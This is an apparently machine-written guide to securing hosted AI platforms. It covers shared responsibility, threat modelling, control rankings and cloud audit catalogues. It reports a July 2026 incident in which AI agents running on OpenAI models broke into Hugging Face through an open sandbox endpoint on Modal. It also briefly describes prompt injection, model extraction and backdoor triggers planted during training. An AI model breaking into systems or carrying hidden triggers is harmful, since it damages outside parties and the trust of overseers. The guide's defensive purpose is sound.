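# Securing AI-as-a-service platforms: reusing cloud, container and outsourcing controls, and adding the ones AI needs

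## What an AI-as-a-service platform consists of and who is responsible for each part

In AI-as-a-service (AIaaS), a provider hosts machine-learning models, or the tools to train and run them, and customers use them over a network. For example, a hospital might send dictated notes to a transcription model in another organisation's data centre, or a start-up might rent graphics processors by the second to run a model it downloaded. Customers don't have to buy the hardware, but they put their documents, and sometimes their own models, on machines they cannot inspect. Several customers, called tenants, usually share those machines. The provider and its customers are both responsible for securing the platform.

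### The forms of the service

The term is older than the present market. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) described customers who reach a provider's ready-made models through an API (application programming interface, the set of calls by which one program uses another), mostly for generic jobs such as translating text or labelling pictures. *Out of Context* (2023) distinguished platforms that automate the building of a model, AI APIs and fully managed services, and left large language models out altogether. With language models included, five forms cover most of what providers now sell:

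- A proprietary model behind an API. The provider keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and sells answers. Whoever has the weights can run the model, which is why the provider does not hand them over.
- Hosted open-weight inference. An outside developer trained the model and published its weights, and the provider runs a copy. Inference is the running of a trained model on an input to obtain an output.
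- Hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains an existing model further on them, and the customer then calls the result.
- A managed machine-learning platform, such as Huawei Cloud's ModelArts. The provider supplies storage, training jobs and deployment tools, and the customer builds a model with them.
- Hosting for customers' own AI applications. The customer brings the code and often the model too. The provider supplies processors and a way to start the code on demand.

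### One request, from key to bill

Suppose a customer's program sends a contract to a hosted language model and asks for a summary. The request travels encrypted over the internet to the platform's gateway, which decrypts it. From there on, the provider's machines handle readable text. Modal, a New York cloud company that hosts AI workloads, has said that a proxy at the edge of its network decrypts requests to its inference endpoints (the network addresses at which programs reach a model) and forwards them through an internal tunnel.

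The customer receives an API key with the contract. This is a secret string that identifies the customer's program and lets it charge usage to the customer's account. The gateway checks the key against the key store. A well-built key store holds only one-way hashes of the keys, so a thief who copies it can't use them to log in. The scheduler then picks a machine that has the right model loaded and some free capacity. It uses the account, the model's name and the length of the request to do this, and does not need to keep the text.

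The inference server is the program that holds the model and computes the answer. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's Triton and TorchServe among such servers. The server runs on an accelerator node, a computer with graphics processors or similar chips, and has already loaded the model's weights from the model registry, the platform's store of model versions. For a few seconds, the node's memory holds the weights, the contract and the half-written summary, often alongside other customers' requests, because inference servers process several requests at once to keep an expensive chip busy. An administrator with full rights on an ordinary node can read all of this data.

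As the platform returns the summary, the metering service counts the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and records the count in the customer's account. The logs store whatever the programs that handle the request write to them.

How much of this data the provider keeps after a request depends on the product, even within one company. Modal keeps the inputs and outputs of ordinary functions for up to seven days. For its inference endpoints it promises zero data retention, meaning that it never writes requests or answers to disk. Metadata stays for the lifetime of the account. Where the customer's own code does the serving, Modal keeps anything that code prints as a container log, for one day on the cheapest plan and thirty days on the next. If the customer's developers forget to remove a debugging line that prints each prompt, the logs will therefore retain those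 prompts despite the zero data retention promise.

Modal encrypts the data it does store. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk, but not from staff who can use the decryption keys. Modal also offers customer-supplied keys, which are worth asking about for this reason.

### One fine-tuning job

A fine-tuning job leaves far more data behind. Suppose a customer uploads ten thousand old support conversations. The file goes into the provider's storage, where the dataset pipeline checks its format, removes broken rows and converts the text into tokens, typically writing a second copy. The scheduler holds the job until enough accelerators are free. A training program then reads the base model from the registry and the examples from storage, adjusts the weights in many small steps, and saves checkpoints (intermediate versions) so that a crash does not lose the whole run. At the end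 it saves the result in the registry, either as a full set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of changes that the inference server applies on top of the base model.

By then the conversations exist as an upload and a tokenised copy, and traces of them remain in every checkpoint and in the finished model, which may be able to reproduce parts of them. Deleting the upload does not remove the tokenised copy or the traces. The customer's staff, the provider's training service and its administrators can read whatever their storage permissions allow. If the base model is proprietary, the customer normally cannot download the finished model and can only call it.

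A customer who rents processors and runs the training itself has the same leftover data, but is responsible for deleting it. On Modal, for example, files in storage volumes stay until the customer deletes them.

### Containers, virtual machines and Kubernetes

Most of these programs run in containers. A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs, which the host computer runs as an ordinary process with two kinds of restriction. Namespaces let the program see only its own processes, files and network connections. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory it can use. All containers on a host normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

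A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a layer of software that imitates a complete computer. CyberDefenders' *Containerization* explains that an attacker who escapes from a container reaches the host and every neighbouring container, whereas an attacker in a virtual machine has to defeat the hypervisor first. Containers are popular anyway because they start in milliseconds and take up megabytes, while a virtual machine takes seconds to start and takes up gigabytes.

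gVisor and Firecracker are compromises between the two. gVisor places a substitute kernel between the container and the host to handle the program's requests. According to Modal, this substitute can make only about 68 kinds of request to the host's kernel, but it slows down programs that use files or the network heavily. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. Modal uses both kinds of technique to separate its customers.

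A sizable platform has thousands of containers, usually managed with Kubernetes. An engineer specifies the desired state, for instance six copies of an inference server with one accelerator each. The Kubernetes control plane then chooses the nodes, starts the containers and replaces any that fail. A second, AI-specific scheduler commonly decides which copy gets the next request. Anyone who gains administrator rights over the control plane can start any program on any node, so such access belongs near the top of most lists of threats.

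### Who owns which part

The cloud industry's name for the division of this work is shared responsibility. Microsoft gives the simplest rule: security duties generally rest with whoever performs the task, though a provider may expose some controls as settings for the customer. Microsoft applies the rule to three layers, namely the AI platform, the application built on it and the way people use that application. Others cut finer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has five roles, according to Virtualization Review (2026): model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from another industry coalition, treats serving a model as a separate role from supplying it. These roles matter when a provider relies on subcontractors. For a customer looking at a single provider, Microsoft's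 rule gives roughly this division:

| Part | Proprietary model API | Open-weight inference | Hosted fine-tuning | Managed ML platform | Application hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator nodes, separation of tenants | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Orchestration and scheduler | Provider | Provider | Provider | Both | Provider |
| Key store and metering | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
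| Secrecy of issued API keys | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Gateway: which endpoints are public, who may call them | Provider | Provider | Provider | Both | Customer |
| Inference server | Provider | Provider | Provider | Both | Customer |
| Model registry: choice and origin of the weights | Provider | Both | Both | Customer | Customer |
| Dataset pipeline and training data | Provider | Outside developer | Both | Both | Customer |
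| Logs | Provider | Provider | Provider | Both | Both |
| Users' accounts, use of the output | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

"Both" usually means that the provider supplies a mechanism and the customer decides how to use it. These are the cells to settle in writing, since misunderstandings about the boundary often lead to security gaps, as Pathade and colleagues note. A typical example is Anyscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* for a managed platform, in which Anyscale alone looks after the control plane but shares responsibility for the data plane with the customer. Responsibility also shifts when a customer takes over part of the platform. Anthropic's *Security model* covers customers who run their AI agents' sandboxes (isolated environments for unvetted code) on their own machines. These customers are responsible for hardening the sandbox and restricting its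 outbound network traffic, and Anthropic does not inspect the result.

The customer's share of responsibility grows from left to right in the table. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that advice, but the table supports it.

### The open endpoint on Modal

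In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They carried out much of the attack from a sandbox on Modal. Hugging Face first described this as an insecure sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure, which left it unclear whether the provider or one of its customers was at fault.

Modal attributed the flaw to a customer. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had deployed an application built to compile and run any code it received, at a public address and without authentication. The intruders' code ran inside that customer's container and affected no other customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face then amended its account to say that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised and that the endpoint was "user-hosted".

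It is less clear who the customer was. The application used the name of CyberGym, a test of AI models' hacking skills by researchers at Berkeley. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that one of them, Jingxuan He, did not know who had set up the application. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records a later correction by Hugging Face, which attributed the deployment to an unknown third party and noted that the original CyberGym has no such endpoint. The Berkeley researchers were therefore not responsible for the deployment either.

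Under the division in the table, the customer was responsible for this flaw and arguably for a second one. In its published terms, Modal leaves customers to decide which endpoints to expose and how callers authenticate, and tells them to restrict outbound traffic from untrusted code. The intruders could attack another company from this sandbox, so any restriction on that traffic was too loose. The evidence that Modal's isolation held is consistent, but it comes from Modal and from Hugging Face's amended account, and both companies have a stake in the finding.

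The party responsible for a flaw may not be the only one able to prevent it. Modal has a workspace setting that blocks unauthenticated endpoints, and it stresses that public exposure is never the default, so someone had to choose it. But an older version of Modal's security page described customers' responsibilities mainly as backups, recovery and availability, and did not mention endpoints. Neither that version nor the newer one is dated, so we can't tell which one this customer could have read. Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, was neither the provider nor the customer, and the shared responsibility model does not cover outside parties.

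### Controls, catalogues, baselines, overlays and attestations

Modal's setting is an example of a control, a technical or organisational measure that lowers a stated security risk. A control catalogue is a published list of controls or of criteria for auditing them. The best known is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Cloud Security Alliance has one specifically for AI, with 18 domains and separate guidance for each kind of provider.

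No system needs every control in a catalogue. A baseline is the set of controls that every system of a given kind must have, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines low, moderate and high baselines for security. An organisation rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (the data's correctness) and availability, then uses the highest of the three ratings to choose the baseline. For example, a service that summarises contracts gets the moderate baseline if leaking them would do moderate harm, even if the service's failure would do little. The organisation then tailors the baseline to its own circumstances.

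An overlay does some of that tailoring in advance, for a whole technology or use. It may be stricter or laxer than the baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline for discussion and not yet a finished standard, shows how this works for predictive AI. The moderate baseline already contains control AC-6, least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The overlay adds guidance: give training pipelines and inference services separate identities, and confine each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. In the fine-tuning job above, the training program could then open the ten thousand conversations and no other customer's files. The overlay also brings in controls that the moderate baseline lacks, among them one against the exfiltration of data, which here extends to information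 about the model itself. (In October 2026 NIST renamed the project *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following an executive order on terminology.)

An attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a provider meets stated criteria, either on one date or over a period. Modal offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report, a common type that covers a period. The auditor examines Modal's own controls but not the applications that customers deploy, so nobody would have learned of the open endpoint from a clean report.

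## Listing and ranking the threats to a hosted AI service

Before choosing controls, a provider or customer needs to list what could go wrong, a process security engineers call threat modelling. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* gives the usual order: define the system's boundaries, name the assets (anything of value that needs protection), map how data moves, and then list the threats. The provider should do this for the whole platform. A customer does it for the parts it controls and writes down what it assumes about the rest, because it will later have to check those assumptions or put them in a contract.

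Ranking comes last because, according to the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends, teams that set priorities early tend to pick the threats that come to mind first, stop looking once they have found a few serious ones, and never go back to the others.

### Assets, attackers and the paths between them

A hosted AI service has six main assets: the model weights, customers' stored data, their prompts and the answers, the keys, the computing capacity, and the availability of the service. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described the weights as an AI organisation's "crown jewels". Computing capacity is easier to overlook, but an intruder can use the platform's machines to harm other people, as happened in the Modal case.

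There are five kinds of attacker, and each starts from a different place:

| Attacker | Starting point | Example of a path | Assets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The public internet | Finds an API key in published code and sends requests with it | Keys, computing capacity |
| Fellow tenant | A container on a shared node | Escapes from the container and reads the inference server's memory | Prompts, weights |
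| Paying customer | A valid key | Sends thousands of queries and trains a copy on the answers | The value of the weights |
| Insider | The provider's administration tools | Copies a fine-tuning upload from storage | Customer data |
| Compromised supplier | A model file or software library | Hides code in a model file, which runs when the server loads it | Everything on the node |

A fellow tenant is usually also a paying customer. The table lists them separately because a fellow tenant attacks through the shared machine, while a paying customer attacks through the model's normal interface, and different controls stop each kind of attack.

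The team finds the paths by following the data. The contract in the earlier example is readable at the gateway, in the memory of the accelerator node and in any log that stores it. For each of these points, the team asks which of the five attackers could reach it, and how. A fine-tuning job adds more points because it leaves behind copies and checkpoints, and an insider who wants the support conversations can go after any of them.

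Six assets and five attackers make thirty pairs, and in some of them the attacker will have no path to the asset. The reason is worth recording. If another tenant can't reach the key store because a network rule blocks the traffic, that rule is a control, and someone has to check next year that it still exists.

### Sorting the threats into three groups

The finished list is easier to use if the team sorts it by the kind of remedy each threat needs.

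Any cloud service faces stolen passwords and keys, container escapes, unpatched software, excessive permissions and floods of traffic. Existing control catalogues deal with these threats. The theft of model weights from storage belongs in the same group because, although the weights are a new kind of asset, stealing them means copying a file, and controls on copying files already exist.

Other threats come from outsourcing. The provider may keep prompts longer than the customer expects, pass them to a subcontractor, change the model without notice or shut the service down. None of this requires a break-in, so the customer has to rely on contracts and on checking the provider's assurances rather than on firewalls. The customer's own staff can also expose data. Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) describes how Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code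 into ChatGPT for help with debugging.

The remaining threats exist only because a model answers requests. They include prompt injection (instructions that an attacker inserts into the text a model reads), model extraction, and membership inference, in which an attacker uses the answers to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker can also craft inputs that keep the model computing for as long as possible. These threats need added controls because older catalogues contain little about them.

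A few threats belong in two groups. For example, a dishonest training service could alter the training code so that the model misbehaves whenever a secret trigger appears in the input. This is an attack on the model, but outsourcing the training exposes the customer to it. It should be listed under both headings because one remedy is to test the model and the other is to choose and supervise the provider.

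### The attack surface of serverless machine learning

Pathade and colleagues (January 2026) wrote one of the few threat lists that start from the platform. They studied serverless machine learning, in which the provider starts a customer's small program, called a function, when a request arrives and charges for the time it runs. They ran image, language and recommendation models on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services, and audited public code, models and container images. They divide the attack surface into five parts, though their detailed taxonomy lists identity and access under infrastructure.

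| Part | What they measured | What they only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A first call after idling took 3.2 to 4.1 seconds, against 0.3 to 0.5 for later calls; 50 simultaneous requests could block functions with large models; 68% of 150 code repositories contained a known vulnerability | That data left over from one call can reach another customer |
| Model | Manipulated inputs fooled the models in 79% to 94% of attempts; queries alone yielded close copies | Poisoned training data, membership inference |
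| Infrastructure | A greedy neighbour made a function 4.7 times slower | Malicious events, such as a crafted file that triggers a function |
| Supply chain | 17% of machine-learning container images had no digital signature | Code injected while a build pipeline packages the function |
| Identity and access | 72% of functions in public repositories had more permissions than they needed | Using those permissions to move into other services |

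The measurements differ a lot in value. An observer can infer from a slow first call that nobody has used the function recently, but this is rarely worth much to an attacker. The leftover data matters more. Pathade and colleagues recovered earlier inputs, predictions and user identifiers from temporary files and program variables, though they say only that such leaks "potentially" cross from one customer to another. They also report side-channel leaks between tenants but give no success rates.

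The audits are easier to interpret but still require some caution, because a known vulnerability in a library isn't always exploitable and public repositories contain many abandoned experiments. Pathade and colleagues also gained administrator rights in 23% of their test environments, starting from a function with few permissions, but they don't say how many environments there were.

The study also proposes a defence and reports that it detects 89.4% of training-data poisoning and 93.6% of malicious events. These figures are hard to judge because the study's own assessment had demonstrated neither attack. Its serverless functions had between 512 megabytes and 2 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large language model. The study is a good checklist for small models on serverless platforms, but weaker evidence about the accelerator nodes that serve chatbots.

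### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP leave out

Most teams begin with a published taxonomy. The three best known differ in what they cover, and all of them are thin on platforms.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, is a taxonomy that treats predictive and generative AI separately. It sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage: the system's availability, its integrity or its privacy, with misuse as a further category for generative models. For predictive models, it also lists six capabilities an attacker may have, such as control over training data or source code. Every paying customer of a hosted model has one of these capabilities, query access, which means they can send inputs and see the answers.

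In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A team that worked from AI 100-2 alone would therefore list model extraction but miss a stolen administrator password.

ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. *Updates* (MITRE ATLAS, 2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. That version also began to grade techniques by evidence, from "feasible" (someone has made it work in research) to "realized" (real attackers have used it). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques from a project to expand coverage of AI agents and language models.

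ATLAS covers part of the platform. Its entry for container escape, which MITRE D3FEND's *Escape to Host* reproduces, is defined broadly enough to include a tenant who exploits a flaw in the shared kernel, although the example given is an AI agent whose altered settings let it run tools outside its sandbox. Trend Micro, a security company, has contributed a case study of data poisoning against a model in a cloud container. For ordinary intrusions, MITRE has a much larger general catalogue, ATT&CK. It had 227 techniques for enterprise systems in October 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), and now includes some that focus on AI. A provider needs both catalogues. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* helps with the next step, selecting and assessing security controls, by linking that work to ATLAS threats.

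OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) based the latest edition on thousands of incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it should have. The other seven include supply-chain risks, poisoning and unbounded consumption. The headings don't include stolen keys, container escapes or the separation of tenants. This makes the list a poor starting point for a provider, though the omissions are reasonable for its intended readers, who build on someone else's model and can't repair the host.

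Two other works fill some of these gaps. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware alongside models and data. Outsourcing risks are harder to find in attack taxonomies because some of them, such as a provider extending its retention period, aren't attacks. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate guide, at least includes a step for verifying the responsibilities of external parties.

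### How RAND ranks controls

A long threat list doesn't tell anyone what to do on Monday. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, offer RAND's answer. They take threats from OWASP's lists and from a taxonomy by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and note beside each control which threats it mitigates. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* then orders the controls by a weighted sum of those threats. With yes-or-no entries, the formula is:

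score of a control = sum, over all threats, of (threat weight × 1 if the control addresses the threat, or × 0 if it doesn't)

A threat weight is a number for how much a threat matters, and is unrelated to model weights. RAND presents the resulting ranking as a starting point, since an organisation's own threats and existing controls may differ.

For a model in a customer-facing product, RAND's top five controls are, in order, filtering harmful inputs, monitoring, firewalls and network separation, protecting keys, and reviewing changes. The full tables in RAND's *Operate* list 11, 9, 8, 6 and 6 threats for these controls, so the ranking follows the number of threats listed. The same is true of models for internal use, where monitoring leads with 19 threats. RAND doesn't give the threat weights where it describes the calculation, but they seem to affect the ranking less than the number of threats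 does.

This method favours vaguely worded controls. "Conduct regular monitoring" can be linked to almost any threat, whereas a limit on requests per user, which an engineer could set up in an afternoon, is linked to three. The method also counts some threats more than once, because the source lists overlap. Prompt injection, "input manipulation attack" and "input manipulation" are separate entries, so a control that filters inputs for an internal model counts as addressing three threats.

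Protecting keys is not among the five top-ranked controls for internal models, but RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* require it for every system. The ranking is for deciding what to do beyond that baseline.

### A worked ranking

Suppose a provider has listed four threats and is considering five controls. The numbers here are illustrative. On a scale from 1 to 10, the provider gives key theft a weight of 2, container escape 3, model copying 5 and malicious model files 3. After reading some breach reports, it raises key theft to 7.

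| Control | Threats it addresses | Score with key theft at 2 | Score with key theft at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limits per account | Key theft, model copying | 2 + 5 = 7 (1st) | 7 + 5 = 12 (1st) |
| Separate kernel for each tenant | Container escape, malicious files | 3 + 3 = 6 (2nd) | 3 + 3 = 6 (3rd) |
| Hiding the model's confidence scores | Model copying | 5 (3rd) | 5 (4th) |
| Scanning model files | Malicious files | 3 (4th) | 3 (5th) |
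| Short-lived keys | Key theft | 2 (5th) | 7 (2nd) |

Changing only the figure for key theft moves short-lived keys from last place to second. A provider with the budget for two controls would now choose short-lived keys over separate kernels. The switch happens as soon as the figure goes above 6, so the team only needs to agree on whether it is above 6, not on its exact value.

Request limits stay first in both columns, but that ranking may be too high because the yes-or-no entries don't show how much each control helps. Request limits reduce what a thief can spend, but they don't keep the thief out. Suppose short-lived keys prevent 80% of the harm from key theft, and request limits prevent 30% of the harm from each of their two threats. With key theft at 7, short-lived keys score 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and request limits score 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, so short-lived keys now rank above request limits.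 These percentages are also guesses.

A customer should adjust its provider's ranking to reflect its own losses. The provider bears most of the loss if someone copies a proprietary model, so a customer might reasonably set the weight of that threat to 0. Request limits and short-lived keys would then tie at 7, and hiding confidence scores would drop to 0.

### Where the threat weights come from

Analysts usually weight a threat by estimating its likelihood and impact. Impact is often easier to estimate, because a customer can work out what a month of stolen usage would cost or what harm a leak of its contracts would do. But hardly anyone has reliable figures for how often a given attack hits a hosted AI platform, so likelihoods are mostly guesses.

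RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) rates the difficulty and consequence of attacks from low to high, sometimes with ranges such as "moderate-high". This avoids false precision, but difficulty is a poor substitute for likelihood. Well-funded attackers will attempt difficult attacks to steal frontier model weights, and many easy attacks make no money.

Published research biases these guesses toward new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues noted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers get credit for new attacks, so they have little reason to write about passwords found in public files. Yet disclosed breaches, including the wave of October 2026, mostly begin with credentials. A team that bases its threat weights on the literature will probably rank model extraction too high and key theft too low, as the provider in the example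 did at first.

OWASP's top ten shows a similar tension between expert judgement and recorded incidents. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that prompt injection, the top risk, has relatively few recorded cases of actual harm. In OWASP's announcement of the list (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a project sponsor, called it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He said expert judgement and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third.

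However, incident data is also biased toward threats that are easy to detect. The use of a stolen key shows up on a bill, but a customer who copies a model through paid queries may look like any other customer. A lack of reported incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a threat is rare.

The scores are still useful if nobody treats them as measurements. A team can give each threat weight a low and a high value, run the ranking with both, and begin with the controls that stay near the top. ATLAS's evidence grades can help set these values, since the team needs a good reason to give a technique that has only worked in a laboratory more weight than one that real attackers have used. Threats at the bottom should stay on the list with a review date, and the provider should recalculate the scores whenever a comparable platform discloses a breach.

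## Applying existing cloud security catalogues to an AI service

A provider that has listed its threats can find most of the controls it needs in catalogues for ordinary cloud services. Two of these catalogues already have AI extensions: Germany's C5 has AIC4, and the Cloud Controls Matrix has the AI Controls Matrix. NIST is preparing AI overlays for a third, SP 800-53.

In all three pairs, the provider first meets the general catalogue and then adds what AI requires. For example, C5's criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to manage risks systematically. AIC4 adds to this without repeating it. Its criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in the process it already has. The provider therefore needs a working risk register first, and then only has to add some entries to it.

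This design saves work because auditors and engineers keep the procedures they know, but the two documents have to be kept consistent. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark has a similar design. Its AI domain includes AI-1, which allows only formally approved models into production, and AI-7, which requires continuous red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses).

### Germany's C5 and AIC4

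Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the voluntary *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in 2021. The criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

Some of these areas are narrower than they sound. BSI considers bias only where it affects information security, because it has no mandate on ethical questions, according to *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, its page of answers about AIC4. Criterion DM-02 requires access management for training data, but an AIC4 audit doesn't establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully. Under EX-01 and EX-02, the provider itself decides whether its customers need explanations of the model's results. It must then document that need, the measures it took and their limits.

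AIC4 takes a similar approach to robustness, a model's ability to keep working on unusual or hostile inputs. BSI concedes that nobody yet knows how far auditors can check it, so AIC4 mostly requires providers to analyse the problem, act on it and disclose any weaknesses that remain. Two providers could both pass even if one's model is much easier to fool, so customers need to read the disclosed weaknesses as well as the auditor's conclusion.

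BSI replaced C5, the more general of the two catalogues, with a new edition in April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), the new edition has 168 criteria in 17 domains and matches the "Substantial" level of the planned European certification scheme for cloud services. It adds criteria on container management, client separation, confidential computing, post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) and supply chains. The supply-chain criteria include software bills of materials, which list a program's components.

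KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance services, gives some of the identifiers:

- OPS-32 and OPS-33 cover confidential computing. The provider documents which parts of its platform the special hardware protects, and gives customers a way to verify what code is running there.
- OPS-34 and OPS-35 cover containers, from building and signing an image to shutting it down.
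- SSO-07 requires a directory of the firms the provider relies on, and notice to customers about subcontractors that process their data.
- SSO-08 requires the provider to authorise updates from component suppliers before they enter the service.

The auditing firm KPMG also counts 14 key management controls in the new edition, up from two in the previous one. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that the container rules are much more precise than before, but that official certification remains costly and manageable mainly for established companies.

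The new C5 criteria become compulsory only for audits that start on or after 1 June 2027. Until then, and for some time afterwards, a customer that receives a C5 report should check which edition the auditor used, because a report on the 2020 edition is poor evidence about the topics that BSI added in 2026.

BSI has decided not to revise AIC4 to match, because international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. It wrote AIC4 with methods such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind, for tasks like classifying images or processing text. It left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, for a later revision. The decision leaves that gap open, although developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning.

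A provider can therefore combine C5 criteria from 2026 with AIC4 criteria that predate ChatGPT. It also has to check for itself that every C5 criterion AIC4 relies on is still in the new edition under the same number. Auditors still sell C5 and AIC4 audits together. KPMG offers AIC4 audits only to providers with a valid C5 attestation, though BSI would in principle accept a comparable cloud catalogue in place of C5.

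BSI has put its newer AI work into other documents. It has issued separate criteria for AI in finance and in the federal administration, which usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes. In July 2026 it published a draft called A5, for AI systems of any kind. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the first module is independent of technology and application, and that the audit method follows C5's. A5 may eventually replace AIC4, but the consultation only closed at the end of August. The advisory firm Rödl & Partner (2025) had instead read the draft of the new C5 as a sign that requirements on the use of AI would be added to C5. Published summaries of the final version don't list AI among the new topics.

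### The Cloud Controls Matrix and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) keeps the controls of its Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) under the same identifiers and adds new controls, so a provider works from a single list. AICM also has a model security domain, which CCM lacks.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) reuses much of the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) v4.1. Its first fifteen controls are six on auditing (A&A-01 to A&A-06) and nine on application and interface security (AIS-01 to AIS-09). For eight of the fifteen, the guidance ends with a note that the CCM steps "apply here as well". For six others, it adds new steps and prints the CCM steps underneath. The remaining control, AIS-09 on input validation, has no CCM steps.

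Much of what the six extended controls add isn't specific to AI. AIS-04, on secure development, adds threat modelling for AI and adversarial tests of language models. But the new steps for AIS-08, on API security, cover encrypted connections, key rotation, default quotas and throttling, which any public API needs. The additions to AIS-03 and AIS-07 don't mention models either. By this count, ten of the fifteen controls have no AI-specific audit step. These controls mostly cover paperwork and software development, though, and the proportion would be lower in the model-security domain.

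AIS-09 is new because the older catalogue had nothing suitable to copy. The auditor checks whether the provider detects, rejects or cleans adversarial inputs, including prompts in several languages and attacks that combine text with images. The provider must also track measures such as the number of attempted prompt injections it detects. That number helps spot trends but is a poor measure of protection, since a filter that misses most attacks will report few of them.

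The steps also change with the reader's role. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's control A&A-01, the auditor of a cloud provider examines the provider's own audit policy, while the auditor of an AI customer confirms that the customer's contracts state audit requirements for vendors. For a company that operates the layer between the infrastructure and the application, the Alliance also wants independent assessments to draw on AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. A provider that runs the machines, fine-tunes the model and serves it has several of these roles. It should read the guidance for each, because the version for infrastructure providers alone will leave out some of its duties.

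### SP 800-53 and its AI overlays

NIST develops its overlays in three steps, described in its January outline (NIST, 2026). It first finds the controls in SP 800-53 that address each attack in AI 100-2. It then marks the controls an organisation should already have, which it assumes are those in the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to a particular use.

The assumption about the baseline matters because AI 100-2 omits attacks on the hosting platform, so an overlay derived from it will too. The moderate baseline, with nearly 300 controls and enhancements (numbered additions to a control), is meant to cover the platform. A start-up that adopted only the overlay would have guidance on extraction attacks but might have no procedure for removing a former employee's account. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may change it.

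The outline works through eleven controls as examples. NIST keeps each control's requirement unchanged and adds to its discussion, the part that explains how to apply the control. The only other addition is to RA-5, vulnerability scanning, where NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the organisation's risk.

However, six of the eleven controls are in the catalogue but outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that implemented only the baseline would not have them. One is SA-15(1), under which a model shouldn't go into service until it meets quality metrics set by the organisation. Another is SI-3(8), which NIST applies to commands hidden in a model's input, much as web developers check form entries for database commands.

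NIST proposes 48 more controls but does not develop them in detail. Some show how broad SP 800-53 already was. SI-19(6), for example, covers differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Others have to be interpreted loosely to apply to AI. SC-5(3) is about detecting denial-of-service attacks, but the draft also uses it to discuss corrupted data and a model that overloads its own system through uncontrolled retraining, so an engineer looking for advice on retraining is unlikely to find it.

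NIST planned to release drafts of the overlays' general volume and the one on predictive AI by the end of June 2026, but its project page, updated on 20 October, still lists the January outline as the latest text. The volume on generative AI, NISTIR 8605B, has no published draft, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. For now, a company that serves a language model must borrow from examples about predicting machine failures and screening job applicants.

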